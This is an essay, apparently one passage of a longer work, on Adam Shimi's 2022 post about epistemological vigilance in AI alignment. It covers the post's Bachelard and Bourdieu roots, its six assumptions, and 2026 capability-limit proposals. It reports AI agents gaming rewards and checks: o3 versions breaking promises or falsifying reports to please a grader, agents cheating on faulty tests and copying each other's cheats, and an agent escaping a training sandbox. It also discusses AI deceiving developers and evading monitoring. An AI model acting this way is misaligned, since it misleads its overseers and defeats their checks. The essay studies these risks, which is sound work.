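# Adam Shimi's "Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment" (2022)

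## Where the idea of epistemological vigilance comes from

Epistemological vigilance is the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's notions, models, methods and experiments. The idea comes from French philosophy of science. Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* applies it to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. Shimi published the post on 6 June 2022, while working at the AI safety company Conjecture. It came out of staff discussions there about why alignment is hard.

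The post relies heavily on the word "optimization", by which Shimi means pushing the physical world into a target set of states, whatever does the pushing. A thermostat does this weakly when it holds a room at twenty degrees. Shimi's own examples are an artificial general intelligence (a system that could match people across most intellectual work), a market, and cancer cells under selection. Cancer cells count even though they have no plan. With AI, he worries about the strength of the push, which he describes as the ability "to figure things out and change the world".

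Shimi's argument concerns six assumptions that scientists and engineers routinely make and seldom state: that the quantities in a problem have limits, that one can experiment on the thing itself, that one can fail and try again, that present behavior is a guide to future behavior, that one can study a phenomenon in isolation, and that a system reacts predictably to interference. He thinks alignment gives reason to doubt all six. He finds a precedent for each doubt in other problems. For example, archaeologists can't experiment on the past, and nobody gets a practice run at preventing a nuclear war. He considers only "the combined undermining of all these assumptions together" unique to alignment. He also says that most of the material appeared earlier, in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and later writers on AI risk, and that his contribution is to spell the assumptions out and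 put them in one place.

Shimi warns against relying on any of the six assumptions without noticing. A researcher who keeps an assumption after arguing for it has done what he asks: "You don't have to accept the issues, just to grapple with them." This is a weaker thesis than "all six assumptions are false".

The uniqueness claim is the weakest part. Shimi matches each assumption with some field where it fails, but he never checks a single field against the whole list. By his own account, three of the six assumptions also fail in the social sciences (present behavior as a guide, isolation, predictable reactions). That probably explains why he took his central term from sociologists.

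### Bachelard's surveillance of oneself

Shimi took the term from *Le métier de sociologue* ("The Craft of Sociology"), a 1968 handbook by the French sociologists Bourdieu, Chamboredon and Passeron. They adapted the idea from Gaston Bachelard (1884–1962), a philosopher of physics and chemistry, and reprinted one of his texts under the heading "The three degrees of vigilance". Bachelard used the word *surveillance* and listed four degrees, though he had doubts about the last.

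The idea of epistemological vigilance comes from "The intellectual surveillance of oneself", chapter IV of Bachelard's *Le rationalisme appliqué* (1949). Bachelard writes that reality is a mass of objections to reason as it stands. To answer them, a scientist has to become two people, one who thinks and one who checks the thinking. This split never becomes natural, and Bachelard thinks it shouldn't, because "a method that became a habit would lose its virtues." The checker can also make mistakes, so their work has to be checked too, and Bachelard uses exponents to mark these levels of checking.

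1. Surveillance. The scientist waits for a definite fact, knowing roughly what it will look like. Bachelard calls this the attitude of the empiricist mind, for which a fact is a fact and nothing more.
2. Surveillance². The scientist watches whether they are applying a method rigorously. This can begin only once there is a method worth respecting, and it feeds on mistakes. One has to have made them first.
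3. Surveillance³. The scientist puts the method itself to the test and risks rational certainties in experience. The method loses its absolute status and becomes one stage in the progress of methods.
4. Surveillance⁴. The thinker questions loyalty even to ends already recognized as rational. Bachelard calls this rare and fleeting, admits that he has hardly any evidence for it, and expects to meet it among poets sooner than among scientists.

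An opinion survey makes the steps easier to see, although Bachelard's own examples come from physics and geometry. A pollster who tallies the yes answers is practicing plain surveillance. Checking that the interviewers followed the sampling rules is surveillance². Asking whether a random sample can answer the survey's question at all is surveillance³, and asking whether anybody should want the number is surveillance⁴.

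The philosopher Jean-Toussaint Desanti, in *Gaston Bachelard ou « La surveillance intellectuelle de soi »* (1984), explains most clearly why vigilance should go past the second step. Once a procedure has proved itself, scientists come to trust it and stop examining it. Just as the empiricist used to say that a fact is a fact, the methodical scientist now feels that a rational procedure is rational and will stay so. Desanti adds that questioning a method doesn't mean discarding it, because the higher degrees of vigilance keep the lower ones, much as squaring two does not abolish two.

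Bachelard takes some trouble to separate all this from censorship. Censorship in his sense is a matter of will, and it is absolute. Surveillance is intellectual, and it is relative to the case. He has Freud in view, whose inner observer mostly prepares a verdict and a punishment; Bachelard wants an inner judge whom the person can judge in return. His most vivid illustration comes from H. G. Wells's memories of two science teachers. Judd, the geologist, made his students draw, paint and take notes exactly as he would have done it himself. Huxley gave them his knowledge and didn't watch them digest it. He kept watch over his science. (Bachelard is not strict about the vocabulary. A couple of pages later he asks for "special censures" to stop people sliding carelessly from theory to experience.)

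### What the sociologists added

Bourdieu and colleagues also contrast vigilance with censorship. They want to give researchers the means to supervise their own work, and they think censors' reprimands only make researchers dread error and retreat into technique. For them, being vigilant means examining the conditions and limits under which a technique or concept is valid, and doing so again for each case, however routine the operation.

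They also describe how vigilance goes wrong. Some people are so cautious about method that they resemble a patient of Freud's who was always cleaning his glasses and never put them on. Others refine a measurement to the last decimal without asking whether the instrument measures what they want to know. They call this second failure a displacement of vigilance, meaning that the researcher is watching for the wrong danger.

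The handbook goes beyond the chapter it borrows from in two ways. One is the weight it gives to everyday notions. Sociologists can't set ordinary life aside in their work as physicists can, because everyone who lives in a society already has explanations of it, and these get into the research through ordinary words. Bourdieu and colleagues call the result "spontaneous sociology" and regard familiarity with the social world as the sociologist's chief obstacle. One of the handbook's examples is the survey question "Did you work today?", which seems to have only one possible meaning. Peasants in Kabylia and peasants in southern Algeria answered it differently. The handbook's explanation is that the question assumed a modern economy's definition of work, while the peasants were using other definitions. A hasty sociologist would put the difference down to absurdity or bad faith.

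The other addition is attention to the researcher's own place in society. Bourdieu and colleagues remark that when intellectuals study how the working classes relate to culture, their own relation to culture also affects the research. They give this as one reason why research on leisure and the mass media so easily absorbs everyday ideas. They therefore recommend the sociology of knowledge as an especially valuable tool for vigilance, using it to analyze the social conditions under which sociologists produce their work. They conclude that no one is ever the sole source of their own errors.

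### Two borrowed examples

Shimi gives two cautionary examples from sociology just before he names the handbook, without saying where he found them. Both have close counterparts in the handbook, though he changes one of them.

His first example, a fair one-line summary of a passage in the handbook, is that a randomized survey assumes that the thing under study doesn't depend on the fine structure of the social network. The handbook draws on the sociologist Elihu Katz, who was looking back at *The People's Choice*, a study of the 1940 American election. Its researchers interviewed a random sample of individuals and unexpectedly found that influence travels in two steps, from the media to opinion leaders and from the leaders to the people around them. Their sample was almost useless for investigating this, because random sampling pulls people out of their groups, and the groups were now the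 object of study. The researchers had to take people's word for whether they were leaders, and they could compare leaders in general with non-leaders, but not a particular leader with his own followers. The handbook suggests instead drawing whole units at random, such as factories or villages, and interviewing everyone inside, though this works less well the more alike the members of each unit are.

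Shimi's version of the second example differs from the handbook's. In Shimi's, a researcher asks children to sort their play activities into three predetermined categories, then takes the result as a "validation" of the categories. The handbook quotes Maxime Chastaing on what he called the psychologist's fallacy. In Chastaing's example, a researcher asks children whether working and playing are the same thing, and the nouns in the question impose the adult distinction. The researcher, not the children, then sorts the answers into three categories (play as ease, play as uselessness and play as freedom), based on what he himself would have meant by the children's words.

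It's a small slip, if it is one, but it makes the mistake look milder than it was. Children who sort the games themselves can object, or leave out a game that fits no category, and an attentive researcher might learn from that. Chastaing's children can't do this because someone else sorts their answers, so no answer they give can count against the categories.

### Three versions of vigilance

Shimi defines epistemological vigilance as "always expliciting and questioning the assumptions behind notions, theories, models, experiments". He never mentions Bachelard's degrees, so matching his definition to one of them requires interpretation, but surveillance³ looks closest. A vigilant alignment researcher in his sense checks not only whether an experiment followed the rules, but also whether experimenting, retrying or isolating the phenomenon can work at all on this problem.

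Shimi differs from Bachelard in one fairly deep respect. Bachelard's scientist tests a method by using it where it can fail, and learns to monitor its application by having misapplied it. Both assume that mistakes show up in time and that the scientist survives them. Shimi doubts this for alignment, because the systems he worries about don't exist yet and the first serious failure might be final. So he has to question the methods mostly by argument and by analogy with other fields, which is a weaker test than the one Bachelard had in mind. A reader who distrusts armchair reasoning about technology could fairly object to this. Shimi would presumably answer that the alternative is to keep trusting the old methods, also without a test.

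Shimi departs from the sociologists in a different way. He lists three difficulties they face: the people they study react to being studied, sociologists have social backgrounds of their own, and folk notions about society are everywhere. His list for alignment includes the first, as doubt that reactions are predictable, and a general form of the third, since the six assumptions are something like the folk wisdom of engineers. It omits social background, so it doesn't address who pays alignment researchers or which ideas their training makes them take for granted.

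He comes close to it once, when he says that applied researchers seldom question whether a system can be studied in isolation, "maybe due to the prevalence of the closed system assumption in ML" (machine learning). Bourdieu and colleagues would treat such a remark as the start of an inquiry, but Shimi leaves it as an aside. The lack of that inquiry seems a loss in a field where many researchers are paid by the companies that build the systems, although a list of technical assumptions is still usable without it.

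It is also questionable whether vigilance can take the form of a list. Bourdieu and colleagues warn against turning precepts of method into recipes. Bachelard's remark about habit suggests a similar problem, since someone who ticks off six assumptions by rote is no longer vigilant about them. Shimi partly guards against this. He calls the list his current best model, expects it to change, and mentions that he split one assumption into two while writing.

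Shimi had been working towards the argument since at least October 2021, when he published an essay called *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*. It begins with a thought experiment in which you have to cure a disease that doesn't exist yet, with no patients to observe and no way to find out whether a drug works. He argued that alignment researchers are in much the same position. The thought experiment alone doesn't rule out waiting for the disease, as medicine has usually had to do, and learning from the early cases how to treat the later ones. In the 2022 post, Shimi addresses this option directly by asking what happens if the first case is also the last.

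## Three assumptions about how a problem can be studied: limits, access and repeated trials

It makes sense to start with limits, because whether there could be a second case depends on how much harm the first can do.

### Boundedness

Boundedness is the assumption that the quantities in a problem have limits that one can estimate. Engineers rely on it constantly. They can design a bridge for the heaviest load it will carry instead of for any possible load. In alignment the quantity that matters is optimization, and Shimi knows of no limit on it except those of physics, which are too loose to design around. He worries most about optimization that nobody can in practice interrupt before it has finished. He calls this "atomic" optimization, a word he borrows from distributed computing (the study of many computers working together).

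Cryptography shows how much a limit is worth. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tries 10^18 keys per second needs 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to get through them all, which is almost 11 trillion years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. The designer can stop there. (Strictly, a limit on the attacker's computing isn't enough. As Shimi says in a footnote, one also needs unproven conjectures about how hard certain functions are to reverse.)

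With no limit on computing power, an attacker could try every key at once and keep the one that yields readable text. A longer key wouldn't help, because the attacker could find a key of any fixed length just as fast.

One old method, the one-time pad, is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The sender combines each bit of the message with a fresh random bit of key. An attacker who tries every key recovers every possible message of that length, including both "attack at dawn" and "attack at dusk", and can't tell which one the sender meant. Both sides must already share a secret key as long as the message, and they can use it only once. A one-gigabyte file therefore needs a gigabyte of key, while the ordinary method needs 16 bytes. So Shimi exaggerates a little when he writes that none of the cryptographic tools "we love and use" would survive an unlimited attacker,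 though the one-time pad is not widely used. His larger point is that removing a limit changes the whole range of possible designs. The pad supports this, since it isn't a strengthened version of the usual cipher.

Removing an assumed limit can leave no design that works. Suppose several computers must agree whether to carry out a bank transfer, and one of them may crash. If every message arrives within a second, the others can treat a longer silence as a crash and decide in a few rounds of messages. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson studied the case where there is no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a machine runs. A silent machine may then have crashed or just be slow, and the others can't find out which by waiting longer. The three researchers proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee both that the working machines agree and that they eventually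 decide, even if at most one machine crashes. Their proof starts from a state in which both outcomes are still possible and shows that some order of messages can keep both possible forever.

Computer scientists respond to this result by weakening their requirements. Some let the machines make random choices, so that they reach a decision with probability one but with no fixed deadline. Others guarantee that the machines never disagree, but accept that progress may stall while the network is unreliable.

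Shimi allows three responses when a limit is missing:

- solve the problem without one
- find a limit that is real and low enough to help, and solve the problem under it
- enforce a limit, and solve the problem under that

Shimi rules out assuming a limit just because it makes a proof work, unless the proof is a first step toward one of the three responses. Otherwise the assumption is "not an argument, just a wish." Asking for less, as the computer scientists do, isn't on his list, though it could probably count as a form of the first response.

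Finding a real limit is harder than it looks because limits go out of date. In 1977 the US government adopted an encryption standard with a 56-bit key. An attacker working at the rate in the example above could try every possible key in less than a tenth of a second.

A commenter under Shimi's post suggested a limit on what AI could do. Engineers have already optimized the world to an extreme degree, the commenter argued, and it is far from certain that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could do things that people can't. Much of the commenter's optimism rested on this. Another reader objected that what matters is whether a superintelligence could work out within a year or two what people would need a century to discover and learn to defend against. If it could, the fact that people would eventually have made the same discoveries would not be reassuring.

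Measuring speed against defense seems right, but the reply shows only that a limit somewhere above human ability may be of no use, not that optimization has no limit. An AI-written proof in November 2026 of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, is some evidence for the reply. It's weaker evidence about factories or weapons, where an AI would also have to wait for physical experiments.

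### A limit that AI companies would enforce

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed something close to Shimi's third response, though the comparison is an interpretation, since nobody in the debate refers to his post. In November Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested that AI labs adopt common limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes a threshold.

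Their suggested measure is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. The model's loss is the average of −log p over a long text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

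Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the yardstick. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

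Kaplan also thinks the number is easy to game, since a lab could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

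Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the curve, but if it is right, a limit set just past GPT-4 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in those years. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress such a limit would miss, using models whose makers publish their parameters. At a fixed perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (with a range of 35% to 75%). On that estimate, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

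A limit on computing power might work no better. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. These included models that advanced the state of the art. Labs get more capability from the same number of operations every year.

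The most damaging comment for Shimi's purposes is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, quoted by Mowshowitz, that nobody had predicted what models would be able to do at each level of OpenAI's curve. Shimi wants a limit on what an AI can do to the world. A limit on perplexity would provide one only if someone could predict what a model at a given perplexity can do, and so far people have found out afterwards.

Altman and Brockman's proposal also lacks enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it names no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no consequence for a lab that breaks the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes was harsher, calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post. That's a bit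 unfair to a first proposal that ties its first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But it is only a plan to have a limit, so nobody could base a safety argument on it yet.

### Direct access

Direct access is the assumption that one can examine the thing under study by experiment. Researchers can probe fluids, brains or institutions, check their theories against them, and even collect data before they have a theory. Shimi wrote in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that there was no artificial general intelligence, nor anything else able to optimize the world as strongly as alignment researchers fear.

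Shimi takes comfort from historical sciences such as archaeology, geology and evolutionary biology, which manage without direct access to what they study. This is only partly reassuring, because a geologist who can't rerun a mass extinction still has the rocks and fossils it left behind, while an AI system that nobody has built has left no evidence. Alignment researchers have to infer its behavior from weaker AI systems, much as a biologist might infer the habits of an unknown animal from its living relatives.

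Those relatives have become much more informative since 2022. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents. These failures happened in real systems, and engineers can trace their causes. Researchers can also test how a model reacts to training, and measure how well it evades monitoring, as Kaplan wants them to.

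This is access to what Shimi meant if the phenomenon is an AI that gets around the people who are supposed to control it, but not if it is optimization too strong for anyone to interrupt. On that strict reading, nobody could ever have direct access in time, because any experiment that researchers survived to report would have studied something weaker. It would be unreasonable to ask for such access, and the useful question is how much researchers can learn from weaker systems.

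Yudkowsky was pessimistic about this in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster published in the same month as Shimi's post. He expected many problems to stay invisible in systems too weak to be dangerous. One is that an AI may behave well in order to deceive its developers. If we assume, for lack of better information, that this problem appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, then around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after AI systems have started to deceive people.

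Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can go on to study the later problems, and if they don't, those problems make no difference because deception alone is enough to kill everyone. This makes Yudkowsky's arithmetic much less persuasive, but it assumes that researchers could tell a solved case of deception from a well-hidden one, which is the hard part of the problem.

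### Iteration

When engineers don't understand a problem yet, they can usually still solve it through iteration, which assumes that they can safely try, fail and try again. When Shimi read about the Apollo program, he was surprised by how often things broke. The Saturn V's engines set off "pogo", a bouncing vibration along the length of the rocket. Secondary engines blew up, and metal sheets warped in simulated space temperatures. Engineers tested everything in as many conditions as they could and kept fixing it until it stopped breaking. They also built in spare systems, but Shimi thinks these wouldn't have been enough without the repeated tests.

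Shimi argues that alignment can't count on repeated trials, because "massive misguided optimization of the world doesn't lend itself to a second try." Even an accident that didn't end the world could be catastrophic on the first attempt. Other fields, such as climate science and the prevention of engineered pandemics, face a similar problem. Shimi sees two solutions, which he considers nearly the same: solving the problem before running the system, or finding guarantees that one can iterate safely even at high levels of optimization.

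The Apollo story is less one-sided than Shimi makes it. Most of NASA's failures happened on the ground. A fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in 1967, and the program survived it. Two months before the first landing, Apollo 10 flew a lander down to about 15 kilometers above the Moon and came back without landing. Still, nobody had landed on the Moon before, and the crew would have had no second try if the landing went badly. So Apollo is also an example of people getting a critical first try right because they had failed many times at smaller things. The ground tests worked because a heat chamber on Earth strains metal much as space does. It is much less clear whether tests on weaker AI systems reproduce the conditions that would make stronger ones fail.

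This is roughly what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about. Yudkowsky thinks people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He expects people would find out which ideas work within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, so he doesn't think the problem is impossible. He also isn't asking for perfection, and would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

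Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of often blurring the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano agrees with the first claim but rejects the second. By 2022, researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) that they couldn't yet meet, and open theoretical questions. Christiano expects plenty of feedback from ordinary research and development.

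The charge doesn't quite fit *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky says that people can learn all sorts of things from less powerful systems. He doubts that those lessons will apply to a highly intelligent system, because he sees the move to one as a drastic shift that opens up options the system didn't have in training. Christiano replies that the foreseeable ways of building AI don't require one big jump, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises.

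Much of the dispute is therefore about how much the last try that people can survive differs from the first one that they can't. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares again argue that methods which work before an AI can kill people may fail once it can. OpenAI took the opposite side that year in a statement of its approach to safety, which said that it had once pictured artificial general intelligence as a single moment but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that's right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how the current one works in use, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

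The sandbox escape fits OpenAI's picture so far. A containment measure failed, and the company noticed and stopped to deal with it. That is one successful round of trial and error with a system that people could still switch off, so we can't infer from it how large the last step will be. Christiano is optimistic about experiments but doesn't claim that the feedback will be sufficient. He expects that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it's too late. He also says that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of iteration, and he'd like one that at least looks workable on paper. His view is therefore closer to Shimi's than his dispute with Yudkowsky suggests.

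Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants more time between tries. His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors without human involvement. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic is taking two smaller steps on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

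In Shimi's terms (the comparison is again an interpretation), a wait makes the sequence of models interruptible, even if no one can interrupt a model that has already got out of control. The wait helps if testers can find in 60 days what they would have missed in one day, but it would do little against a flaw that appears only when a model has real power. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's related worry that, if pretraining were limited, labs could spend the intervening time finding better ways to train models.

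### How one failure leads to another

Shimi points out that the failure of one of these assumptions can undermine another. For example, an engineer testing a rocket engine knows how much energy the fuel holds, so they can work out how far away to stand, and an explosion destroys only one engine. Without that figure, they couldn't know what distance is safe, and even the first test would be risky. Shimi argues that unboundedness undermines iteration in the same way, because nobody can put a limit on how bad a failed first try would be. He later used the phrase "unbounded atomic optimization" to describe the lack of a limit combined with the lack of a chance to interrupt.

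Researchers can't rely on iteration if the first failures of powerful AI systems might not be survivable. They would then have to do at least part of the work before they have direct access to those systems, either by solving alignment in advance or by showing that it is safe to iterate. Shimi says that people regularly treat the lack of access as a reason to wait and study the real systems once they exist, which would be sensible if the first failures were survivable.

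The first step in the argument is weaker than Shimi makes it sound. Someone can be unable to limit the damage from a first try without expecting the damage to be large, and people often go ahead with things whose worst case they can't bound. Shimi also needs the premise that catastrophic failure is likely enough to matter, which he takes from the wider literature on AI risk without arguing for it in the post. A reader who thinks such a failure is very unlikely can accept everything he says about limits and still prefer to wait.

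The best argument for the proposals of late 2026 is that a limit on AI could make repeated trials and access possible. If labs could keep AI at a level where failures are survivable, they could iterate there, and every system they built would give them some access to the next. Before raising the limit, they would still have to show that what they learned below it holds above it.

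## Three assumptions about how systems behave: stability, isolation and simple reactions

Lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones only if behavior is regular enough to extrapolate, and Shimi's other three assumptions concern this regularity. For each one, an experiment from 2026 serves as a partial test. Pairing the experiments with the assumptions is an interpretation, since Shimi wrote his list four years earlier and nobody designed the experiments to test it.

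### Relaxed ergodicity

A system is ergodic, in the strict sense, if the long-run average along one trajectory equals the average over all its states. If the system passes through states x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, then for almost any starting point and any quantity f that one can measure,

(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_T)) / T → Σ f(x) · p(x) as T grows,

where p(x) is the equilibrium probability of state x. Shimi's example is gas in a box. One molecule, followed for long enough, spends half its time in the left half of the box, and at any given moment about half of all the molecules are there. A snapshot of all the molecules therefore tells a physicist about the future of each one.

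Shimi's relaxed version requires only that averaging over what a system may do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later, for almost all the courses it could take.

Even a simple bet can violate this assumption. In an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a coin toss adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% per toss, so after 100 tosses the average over very many players is about 130 times the stake. A typical player, with 50 heads and 50 tails, has 0.9^50 of the stake left, or about half a percent. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money. Shimi makes a related point using "Extremistan", Nassim Taleb's name for settings where one outlier can matter more than everything before it.

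Shimi's main worry is about cases where, unlike in the bet, something is steering toward an outcome, because strong optimization makes improbable states of the world probable. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.001 on each independent draw. The chance of it appearing at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, in 1,000 draws and 99.3% in 5,000. An optimizer that can make 5,000 attempts, recognize the outcome and keep it will almost always get it. A tester who watches 300 ordinary runs has a 74% chance of never seeing it.

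In this example, someone who knew the present probability and what the optimizer was looking for could still have worked out the result in advance. The mistake is to weight outcomes by how often they happen now. Shimi seems to agree, since he describes instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources) as a qualitative prediction of how the probabilities will shift.

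"Distribution shift" is probably a better name for the problem than "ergodicity", which is slightly misleading. Machine learning researchers already use "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later, and Shimi writes about what happens "after the distribution shifts". If an optimizer drives the world into one state from any starting point and holds it there, the result is ergodic in the strict sense, because every trajectory has the same long-run average. The problem is with the average over present possibilities. But "distribution shift" suggests an accidental change in the inputs, whereas the shift Shimi means has a direction and a cause.

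Reward-seeking is a problem for anyone who relies on a model's present behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the grader acts just like one that follows the developers, so averaging over more behavior doesn't help to tell them apart.

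The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the models believed instead. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, from a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on the reverse. The documents included both preferences because, in early trials, models given only one party's preference tended to infer that the other parties shared it. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no such behavior to imitate.

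They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. Averaged over the two beliefs, the rate rose only from 32% to 48%, but the effect of the belief grew much more. Believing that the grader rewarded task completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one.

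The pattern recurred in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports and in harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, while the balance among those three changed much less. The increase wasn't uniform, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

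Anyone who had studied only the early version would have misjudged the late one, for roughly the reason Shimi gives, since reinforcement learning selects whatever scores well. But the evidence comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers also had to retrain each version to measure it, and they have to assume that the retraining changed only the beliefs they meant to change. The average trended upward across the saved versions, so someone measuring it partway through could probably have guessed where it was going. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that researchers can anticipate some shifts if they measure the right thing.

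### Closedness

Closedness is the assumption that one can study a phenomenon by itself or in a simplified environment. Shimi acknowledges that much of science depends on this assumption. He thinks it suits optimization especially badly, because the alignment problem lies in optimization's effects on the wider world, and because an optimizer can use whatever the simplified picture leaves out.

He compares this with side-channel attacks in computer security, which exploit physical details that the formal description of a system omits. Shimi mentions a processor's power consumption, but time is easier to explain. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. On paper, the program reveals only "yes" or "no", so an attacker might need to try all 26^8 combinations, or about 209 billion guesses. In practice, a guess with the right first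 letter takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker with a precise clock can therefore find each letter in at most 26 guesses, and the whole password in at most 208. The analysis on paper was correct about everything it included, but it left out time. Programmers can fix the problem by making every check take the same time, once somebody notices that the timing reveals information.

Shimi says alignment theorists have examined closedness more than applied researchers have. He points to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and to John Wentworth's work on abstraction, which studies what information about one part of a system matters far away from it. He gives no evidence for the comparison. But Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, similarly complains that researchers have mostly treated reward hacking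 (earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading) as a property of a single model and tested models alone.

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Passing the faulty test therefore meant cheating. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents of the same model in teams with a shared record of each other's code, which an automatic check labeled as accepted or rejected. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

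Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might hope. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This gap is weaker evidence than the other results because Vaid assigned only the planted cheaters at random. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating down to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% in networks where the honest agents were silent.

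The jump from 7% to 94% exaggerates the effect of working alongside other agents. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the same model, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. The effect is still large, but for the main model a good part of the original gap was due to wording.

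The result therefore partly supports Shimi. Tests of lone agents were badly misleading about teams, but Vaid found out why largely by showing single agents a prepared record and changing one line at a time, which is also a simplified environment. Isolation worked once the experiment included the record and the sentence. The hard part is knowing beforehand what to include, and Shimi says much the same when he warns about deciding "which details can be safely ignored".

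Three features of the experiments limit how far the result generalizes. About four fifths of the 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of the comparison group, but the rate was only 39% when a fresh agent took over with just the first agent's notes.

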